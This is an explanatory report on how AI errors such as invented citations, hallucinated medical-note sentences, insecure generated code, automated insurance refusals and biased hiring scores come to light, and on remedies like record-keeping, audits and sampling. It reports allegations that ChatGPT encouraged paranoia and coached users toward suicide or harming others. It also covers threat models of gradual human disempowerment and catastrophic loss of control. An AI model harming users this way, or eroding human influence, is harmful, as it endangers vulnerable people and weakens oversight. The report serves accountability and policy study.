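Deloitte gave the public a different explanation. The disclosure it added to the corrected report, published on 3 October, described an AI tool for analysing computer code, which the department had approved. Rudge took this as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, but Deloitte's letter said the false citations came from the formatting work. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had done so.

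DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte did so. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, and the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The corrected report also needed correcting, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

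A year after the refund, Western Australia is asking Deloitte for its money back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*. The state had paid A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. In October 2026 a Reddit post pointed out invented references in the study. Deloitte called them minor errors, and the government told the firm to fix them. Guardian Australia then checked the sums in the appendix and found one total given as A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million.

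Anyone with a calculator could have found the wrong total, but apparently nobody did until the fake references gave a reporter a reason to check. As in the Arizona and Georgia court cases, the invented sources led readers to other errors. Nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong sums.

### A slower discovery in Newfoundland

Deloitte also wrote a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province published it on 29 May 2025, as announced in *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025). The first public report that some of its sources did not exist came 177 days later.

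The local news site The Independent discovered the false citations in the provincial healthcare report. It had reason to be suspicious, because another provincial policy paper, on education, had just turned out to contain fabricated sources. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes research papers that nobody had written, and at least four citations were false. According to Fortune (2025), the 526-page report used made-up papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with studies they had not worked on.

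The government had paid for the plan and hardly acted as Deloitte's opponent. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) cites internal emails showing that the government gave Deloitte its draft reply to The Independent's questions, and that Deloitte asked for a small edit. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of a review. The health minister was unhappy with the draft and wrote her own reply. The department still stands by the plan, saying the false citations did not affect its forecasting model.

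A resident named Chris Bruce complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided to investigate. In May 2026 it told him that it had no jurisdiction because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company not registered with the regulator, and not with the accounting firm Deloitte LLP. A court can punish the lawyer who signed a filing, but readers could not tell from the name "Deloitte" on the cover which company was responsible.

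In *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, Brake mentions no refund but reports that the province changed its purchasing rules within days of the exposure. Bidders must now declare any intended use of AI, and the government can refuse or audit it. This deals with the problem DEWR complained of, that a client doesn't know how the consultant used AI, but someone still has to check the references.

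### Invented references in research papers

Most invented references in scientific papers get past review, even though a checker has almost everything needed to catch them. Each reference names a work that either exists or doesn't, and large free indexes list most cited works. Authors put their names on their papers, and journals and the main AI conferences have other researchers review each paper before accepting it.

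The best measurement comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large academic indexes, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of typos or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into use.

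By August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of medical and biological journal articles, were invented. The share was 1.91% in SSRN, which holds unreviewed papers in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied. Their method can't identify individual fakes, but it doesn't rely on anyone having noticed them. No comparable estimate exists for court filings.

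The study also measured how many invented references got past two kinds of checks. The moderators who screen manuscripts before they appear on arXiv, the main site for unreviewed papers in physics and computing, let through an estimated 78.8% of them. The researchers then followed biology papers from first draft to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references in the drafts were still there after reviewers and editors had checked the papers.

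This is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the affected papers contain only a few fake references among many real ones, and looking them all up doesn't help a reviewer judge the methods and results. The people named in the fakes also have little reason to complain, since an extra citation does them no obvious harm. When the name on an invented reference matched a real scientist, that scientist tended to be prominent already, with 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real references.

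GPTZero, which sells detection software, searched papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers, about 1%, contained fabricated citations. GPTZero gains from finding fakes, but readers can check each reference it named. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another big AI conference, then hired the company to check submissions.

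Academics have also counted invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked at every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education research and, after checks by hand, confirmed only 30 as invented. At the field's main American conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Because most of the suspicious references could not be confirmed as invented, organisers can't simply reject every paper that a program flags.

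Conference organisers have responded in different ways. The NeurIPS board said it was "actively monitoring developments". A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), took this to mean that the board did not know what to do with the 53 papers. ICLR's organisers said they hold authors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce and would reject papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it.

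The organisers of ACL 2026, the main conference on language technology, went furthest. They ran the final versions of accepted papers through an automated check, had experts confirm each suspect reference, and found over 100 papers that cited works that don't exist. ACL rejected them all, though some authors may already have booked travel. Like a court, it didn't need to prove that AI was involved, because its rules forbid nonexistent references, whoever wrote them. The authors can submit again through the normal process, so the penalty is a lost publication and a delay. For a young researcher looking for a job, that can do more harm than the typical fine does to a lawyer.

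### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The fastest exposure of invented material outside the courts took a week. On 22 May 2025, a US government commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report on childhood disease. The report had 73 pages and 522 citations, and Kennedy praised its "gold-standard" science.

Reporters at the news site NOTUS spent five days checking the citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. Seven of the sources did not appear to exist. NOTUS's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) describes how the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised when reporters told her that the report named her as first author of a study on anxiety in adolescents. Another researcher,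 Farber, also denied writing the paper credited to him. He said that even his real research, which covered one health plan in Texas, could not support a claim about the whole country.

Asking the supposed author is a quick way to check that a reference exists, and it worked in Australia too. There is no good equivalent for catching real sources that are misdescribed. NOTUS also found several of these, but only because its reporters read the studies.

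The government updated the report on 29 May and called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors", according to NTD's *MAHA Report Updated After Nonexistent Citations Found* (2025). *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the new version replaced the fake references with others that supported the same findings, and reworded the findings in some places. Experts told Tuquero that invented titles and misdescribed papers are typical of AI. Their opinion is weaker evidence than Deloitte's letter, in which the firm itself said what its staff had done.

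The commission published the report collectively, so there was no signature like the one on a court filing, and no outside contractor to ask for a refund. Taxpayers and readers bore any harm from the false references. Similar problems have turned up in other countries, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI inventions that embarrassed governments.

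### Invented sentences in medical notes

Many doctors now use software that records an appointment, transcribes it and drafts the medical note. Readers can check an invented sentence in such a note only against the conversation, because there is no citation to look up.

Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured the problem in the first step. They ran OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper on thousands of short recordings in 2023, and about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Roughly 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as by adding violence. The speakers included people with and without a language disorder, but the recordings were not of medical appointments, so the rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

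In a later study, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated, or about four invented sentences in every ten notes. The clinicians judged 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The researchers tested 18 set-ups, some worse than others, so 1.47% is not the error rate of any product in use. Both measurements are also old for a field in which models change every few months.

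In both studies, the researchers could find the errors because they had the recording or a transcript. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose tool was based on Whisper, deleted the original audio after transcription for "data safety reasons". There is a good privacy argument for deleting the audio, but doing so removes the evidence needed to check the transcript. The doctor can still compare the draft with memory on the same day. A patient who finds a symptom they never mentioned in the record a month later has only their own recollection to dispute the doctor's signed note.

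Most patients never look that closely. A false entry could surface if another doctor acted on it and something went wrong, but it would be hard to show whether the software invented it, the patient said it, or the doctor misheard. In the cases described here, no one traced a costly error back to a medical note.

### Which missing condition matters most?

The table compares these settings with the courts on the five conditions that help expose an invented case.

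| | Can a reader check it? | Does someone gain by checking? | Must someone read it? | Who signed it? | Is the outcome public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Yes | Yes, the opponent | Yes, the judge | A named filer | Usually |
| Consultant's report | Yes | Only outside critics and journalists | The client, but it may not check references | The firm | If the press finds out |
| Research paper | Yes | Rarely | Reviewers, but they seldom check references | Named authors | Sometimes |
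| Government report | Yes | Journalists and political opponents | No | A commission or department | If the press finds out |
| AI-written medical note | Only with the recording | Rarely | The doctor who signs | The doctor | Almost never |

The biggest obstacle to exposing invented material in medical notes is that the audio has been deleted, so even a patient with a strong motive can't check a note against it. In the other settings, readers can look up the references. The most likely reason some fakes still survive there for months or for good is that nobody gains enough from checking.

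Science gives the best support for this. Its references are easy to check and its authors are named, yet most fakes survive peer review. But an opponent isn't strictly necessary. ACL's organisers found over 100 bad papers on their own once they made checking references part of their job, much as Judge Aycock found the fakes in Mississippi. Somebody needs a motive or a duty to check the references specifically, and a general duty to read the document isn't enough.

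The three government reports are much weaker evidence. Reporters had an obvious reason to examine a report from a politician as controversial as Kennedy, and they exposed it in 7 days, compared with 49 for the Australian report and 177 for the Canadian one. Motive could explain those differences, but so could length, equally well, since the reports had 73, 237 and 526 pages respectively. The sample also includes only reports that were exposed, so a fair test would need a random sample of government reports, some controversial and some obscure.

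Courts differ from other institutions more clearly in what happens after the discovery. A judge can order a lawyer to explain an invented case under oath. The journalists who questioned Deloitte had no such power, and Deloitte's account of the formatting work became public only when two departments released the firm's letters. DEWR got some of its money back because it was the client, but the regulator in Newfoundland could do nothing.

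The standard for a proper correction is also lower outside the courts. The Australian and US governments kept their reports' conclusions, changed the references and called this a correction. When a lawyer did much the same, the federal court in Oregon treated it as a cover-up.

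## Which other AI failures could be exposed by delayed damage?

Faulty computer code is the AI failure most likely to be exposed by delayed damage, because programmers record every change and a serious fault usually breaks something people need. Wrongful insurance refusals, biased hiring software and harmful chatbot advice can also come to light through the damage they do, but victims struggle to prove what part the AI played. Slightly slanted advice, lost skills and a slow loss of human influence may never produce an event that anyone could trace to AI.

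### Four links between a failure and its correction

Damage leads to a correction only if four things happen in turn. Somebody has to check the AI's output or its results, and the check has to reveal the error. Somebody then has to trace the harm to the AI, or to a person who vouched for its output. Finally, the consequence has to reach a party that can change the behaviour. The chance of a correction is therefore:

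chance of a check × chance that it reveals the error × chance of tracing the harm × chance that the consequence reaches someone who can act

The table applies this to an invented citation in a brief and to a health insurer's wrongful refusal to pay for nursing care after a hospital stay. Most of the numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the chain works. Two of the figures for refusals are real and come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance within Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older Americans. In June 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed.

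| Link | Invented citation | Wrongful refusal of nursing care |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody checks | 30% | 18% |
| The check reveals the error | 95% | 95% |
| Somebody traces the harm | 95% | 10% |
| The consequence reaches someone who can act | 50% | 20% |
| All four | 13.5% | 0.34% |

On these numbers, an invented citation is about 40 times as likely as a refusal to lead to a correction. For citations, the step least likely to happen is the check, and if somebody looked up every citation, the chance of a correction would rise to 45%. For refusals, the least likely step is tracing. Perfect records of what the software did would raise the chance of a correction to 3.4%, while an appeal against every refusal would raise it only to 1.9%.

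The citation figures are based on the assumption that the filer is the party who can act. Developers rarely face any consequence. If the chance of a consequence reaching a developer were 1%, the total for citations would fall to 0.27%, below the figure for refusals.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives the right answer only if each is the chance of that link once the earlier ones have happened. Separate averages can mislead, because a serious harm tends to be more likely to pass each link. Suppose half of all failures are serious, with a 50% chance of a check and a 50% chance of a consequence, and the other half are trivial, with a 10% chance of each. Both averages are 30%, which multiply to 9%, but 13% of failures actually get through both links, and nearly all of those are serious. The links also affect each other. When courts make filers pay the other side's costs, opponents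 have more reason to check.

An AI system can make the same mistake thousands of times, and one proven case may be enough to get it fixed. If 1,000 patients suffered the same wrongful refusal and their chances were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one case got through all four links. But if the insurer kept no record of what its software recommended, all 1,000 cases would probably fail together at tracing. This is why lawsuits over AI involve so much argument about whether people can combine their claims and see the company's records.

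### Faulty and insecure code

People check software by using it. If a bug breaks a shop's payment page, the shop loses sales within hours. Most programmers use version control, which records each change and who made it, so they can often trace a fault to a particular edit by a particular AI agent. They can then repair the code and stop using an agent that keeps making mistakes. The companies that train coding models also use them on their own software, so some of the bugs affect them too.

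Security flaws are harder to notice because an insecure program works normally until someone attacks it. Semafor reported in May 2025 that an employee of Replit, which sells an AI tool for building apps, had scanned 1,645 apps made with a competing tool, Lovable. In 170 of them, anyone could read users' information, such as names and email addresses. The owners had often chosen such a tool because they could not program, so few could have found the flaw.

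Like an opposing lawyer, the Replit employee had a competitive reason to look, and one scan could cover every app. Attackers have an even stronger reason to look, but they benefit from keeping quiet about what they find. If they steal data unnoticed, the owner may not find out until it turns up for sale, if ever.

### Refusals of insurance

A patient learns of an insurance refusal at once but can't see whether software led to it. About half of the requests that HHS OIG studied went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled their own requests. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

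These figures also don't show how many refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Even if every reversed refusal was wrong and every confirmed one was right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, depending on how many of the 82% that nobody appealed were wrong. Some reversals may not reflect an error by the insurer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the first request may have lacked the required documents.

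A reversal costs the insurer little, since it only pays for care it should have covered anyway. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If an insurer wrongly refused 100 such stays, and patients appealed and won at the rates above, it would pay for 17 stays and save about $1.3 million on the other 83. The real saving would be smaller because some of those patients would need other care. KFF suggests that insurers may expect few appeals and give in to those they get, because losing before an independent reviewer would lower the plan's public quality rating. If so, appeals correct individual refusals without changing the system that produces them.

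The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in 2023, accuse UnitedHealth and naviHealth of using an AI program called nH Predict to refuse care that their insurance contracts covered. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It had told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions, and the judge let the contract claims proceed on that basis. So the plaintiffs may only have to prove that the program replaced the people UnitedHealth had promised, not that it was inaccurate.

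The plaintiffs need UnitedHealth's records to prove their claim. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI review board's records on the program, but not the source code, data or rules.

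Some of the documents go back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it started using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict. Because the company started using both together, that comparison can't show which of them caused the rise.

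UnitedHealth got an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Very few patients could obtain and study that much material alone.

Many of these patients die before the result. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, named Carol Clemens and William Hull as plaintiffs. By August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) listed representatives of their estates instead. Five of the eight plaintiffs it listed were estates or people acting for them. No court has found that a refusal caused any of the deaths.

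### Biased hiring software

Job applicants know even less than patients, because employers seldom explain a rejection and often don't reply. Derek Mobley, an African-American man with anxiety and depression, says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He complained to the federal employment regulator in June 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023, according to the Mealey's report *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

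In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse Mobley's request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

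Workday mostly disputes that the alleged harm can be traced to its AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that employers made the decisions. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to disclose contained no ages. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, about nine years after Mobley's first applications.

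One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. It relies on the plaintiffs reporting the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people joined this lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the features were biased. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants within each group of employers.

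Such a test could prove bias without identifying any of the victims. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants are equally qualified, and the software lets through 100 of the younger ones but only 70 of the older. Bias has denied 30 older people a chance at the job. But the software rejects 930 older applicants in all, so each has only about a 3% chance of being one of the 30.

*The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* (Dewees, 1992) describes the same problem with pollution. Courts traditionally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused a particular person's illness. If a factory's pollution raised the local rate of lung cancer by a third, it would be responsible for one case in four, so no patient could win. American discrimination law is more helpful to claimants because it lets them use statistics about a whole group, so it is important for Mobley to keep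 the group together.

### Chatbot advice that injures people

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI points to its protections for young users, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break.

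Chatbot conversations can leave unusually good evidence. After a death, relatives may find the whole exchange on a phone, with the exact words and times. It's harder to prove that the chatbot caused the death, because a person who discusses suicide with it may already have been in danger. The states avoid some of this difficulty by suing under consumer protection laws. They say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and a state can generally seek penalties for deception without proving what caused each injury.

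If the states win, OpenAI will face the consequences directly. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages, civil penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Joint action by states has worked before. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

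The product may have changed by the time a court rules on it. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that everything in the complaints may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

Medical injuries are harder to trace than these deaths. If a chatbot tells someone that a symptom is harmless, the person may see a doctor months too late. The doctor has little reason to ask about a chatbot, so nobody reads the conversation.

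### Failures with no event to trace

Suppose a chatbot slightly favours expensive products and costs each of 10 million users $5 a year. Together the users lose $50 million a year, but none of them is likely to notice. Checking a single answer wouldn't reveal the problem, because the recommended product exists and works. A researcher would have to ask the same question thousands of times with small changes and look for a pattern.

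Loss of skill is also hard to notice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes might explain part of the fall. A patient whose doctor missed a growth could develop cancer years later and have no way of knowing that the doctor's skill had declined.

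Lost skill also weakens the first two links for other failures. For example, lawyers who let AI read their cases may get worse at noticing when it misdescribes one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest harm of this kind. It argues that ordinary, step-by-step progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system turns hostile and no single breakthrough occurs. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does more of the work, employers need fewer workers, and governments that raise less money from workers have less reason to listen to them. People then have less power to change course.

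Checking each step in this process might reveal no mistake. For example, an employer might replace a team with software that does the job better, as promised. The damage comes from many such replacements combined, and no single employer causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having many contributors and no single defining event. It describes small disruptions weakening society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The damage would then be obvious, but too late for the warning to be useful.

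The last link is even more likely to fail. A court can still fine a lawyer no matter how long an invented case goes unnoticed. But if people gradually lose influence, they also lose the means to correct the problem once they discover it.

This outcome is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Strikes, elections or expensive failures could interrupt that progress. Whether this happens in time depends on people noticing the trend while they still have the power to act.

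### When liability deters less than regulation

Economists have studied a similar problem with pollution and accidents. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares lawsuits after harm with rules that apply beforehand. Lawsuits work less well when the injurer can't pay for all the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. Dewees explains that pollution victims seldom sue because each may suffer only a little, the injury may appear years later, and the evidence of its cause may be purely statistical.

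A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. The accident would do harm *h*, the company has assets *y*, and the chance of a lawsuit after the harm is *q*. The company chooses *x* to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

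A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If an accident would do $20 million of harm, but the company owns $5 million and the chance of a lawsuit is 10%, it will take as much care as if the harm were only $500,000.

The AI failures described here meet the conditions for weak liability to very different degrees:

| Failure | Is the harm spread thin? | How long is the delay? | Can the injurer pay? | Is a suit or penalty likely? |
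|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | No | Weeks or months | Usually, but some filers can't | Yes, once somebody finds it |
| Insecure code | Often | Months or longer | Often not, if the app's owner is small | Only after a known breach |
| Refusal of insurance | No | Years | Yes | No, since few patients even appeal |
| Biased hiring | No, but the victims are hard to identify | Years | Probably | Only if applicants can combine claims |
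| Harmful chatbot advice | No | Months or years | Usually | More for a death than for an illness |
| Slanted advice | Yes | Possibly for ever | Yes | No |
| Loss of human influence | Yes | Possibly decades | No | No, as there is no one defendant |

Insurance refusals don't fit the theory well. A $16,000 stay is a large loss for one patient, and the insurer can easily afford to pay, yet most refusals go unchallenged. The patients are ill and need care within days, which probably discourages them from challenging a refusal as much as a small, widely shared loss would.

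Delay can weaken deterrence even when a lawsuit is certain. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year treats a $10 million payment nine years away as a cost of about $5 million today. Managers who expect to leave before then may care even less.

In Shavell's model, it is best to use both rules and liability, unless the threat of liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rules. Rules alone can fall short because a regulator knows less than a company about that company's own risks, so a single standard will demand too much care from some companies and too little from others. Combining a duty to verify with sanctions fits this approach for invented citations. Preventing slanted advice and the loss of human influence would depend almost entirely on rules and monitoring.

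### Will exposure get easier?

There are good reasons to be hopeful. Chatbots and coding agents can record what they do in far more detail than a human adviser, and AI can help investigators read the tens of thousands of documents in a case like *Lokken*. Institutions have changed their rules after their mistakes were exposed, as the Newfoundland government did with its purchasing. Once lawyers work out how to win one claim over an AI refusal, lawyers for later claimants can use the same approach.

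Invented citations are the easiest of these failures to catch, because anyone can look them up, yet the recorded cases multiplied for three years. That is a fair reason for pessimism about biased scores, which nobody can see. But much of the growth came from more people using AI and more people checking its work.

Tools that look up each citation in a database may partly explain the fall in new citation cases during 2026. There is no database of the patients an insurer should have approved, so the same kind of check won't work for insurance refusals. Automatic checking works better for code, which programmers can test.

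Penalties could also teach people to remove only the errors that others can see. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 of them easy to spot and 40 hidden. Its developer removes 50 of the easy ones, but only 30 of those become correct answers and the other 20 become hidden errors. Courts would see errors fall by 83%, from 60 to 10, while the true total fell from 100 to 70. The shift from invented cases to misdescribed real ones would fit this pattern, though the strongest models in the Colombian test reduced both kinds of error.

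Companies can do the same with their conduct. If an insurer reverses refusals only when patients appeal, it fixes the ones that outsiders would otherwise review. A company that loses lawsuits because of its logs also has a reason to keep fewer logs, so voluntary record-keeping may decline just as courts start to rely on it.

### Ways to supply the missing link

Since each failure breaks down at a different link, no one remedy would suit them all.

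**Record-keeping** helps most with tracing. If Workday's customers had to record whether a feature was on and what score it gave each applicant, the parties could settle who was scored without years of argument. An insurer could record what its software recommended, who reviewed the recommendation and how long the review took. These records have to last for years. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from high-risk systems, which include hiring software, but Mobley made his first complaint about three years after he started applying. Longer storage puts applicants' and patients' private data at greater risk, so the law should also limit who can see it.

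**Incident reporting** laws require companies to tell the authorities about a failure before a victim proves it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws target extreme dangers. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, for example, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrongful refusal or a biased score would not qualify, and a slow loss of influence produces no incident to report.

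Regular statistics can reveal problems that incident reports miss. Since March 2026, American health insurers in several public programmes have had to publish how often they refuse requests to approve treatment and reverse those refusals on appeal. KFF found that UnitedHealth refused 17% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage in 2025, while Elevance refused 5%. But insurers don't have to give the number of requests or break the figures down by type of care, so readers can't tell whether a company has a low refusal rate simply because it requires approval for many routine treatments. None of the required figures shows whether AI was involved.

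**Audits** can find failures that victims can't detect themselves. A patient sees only one refusal, but HHS OIG could compare 19 insurers covering about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). However, audits find only the problems they test for. New York City's required bias audits of hiring software cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not have tested the age discrimination claim against Workday.

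**Routine sampling** comes closest to replacing damage as the way errors are discovered, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. A regulator could pick 400 unappealed refusals at random and have independent doctors review them. If the doctors found 30% of them wrong, the true share would probably be between about 25% and 35%. The regulator could then charge the insurer for the estimated total, not just the sampled cases. With 10,000 unappealed refusals at $16,000 each, a 30% error rate would come to $48 million. Medicare already uses samples this way to recover overpayments from hospitals and doctors.

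Measuring changes in rare errors requires larger samples. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, a sample of 400 would include about four such briefs, too few to show whether the rate had halved a year later. A sample of 10,000 would include about 100, and a fall to 50 would be clear. Reviewers should also read the cited cases instead of only confirming that they exist.

Sampling can also reveal lost skills. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI each year and compare the results with earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection on the loss of human influence, along with regulation and international coordination. A government could track how much of people's income still comes from work, or how many official decisions a person can still overturn. Publishing such figures would not oblige anyone to act, so legislators would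 have to decide in advance what level should trigger action, while voters still have the power to hold them to it.
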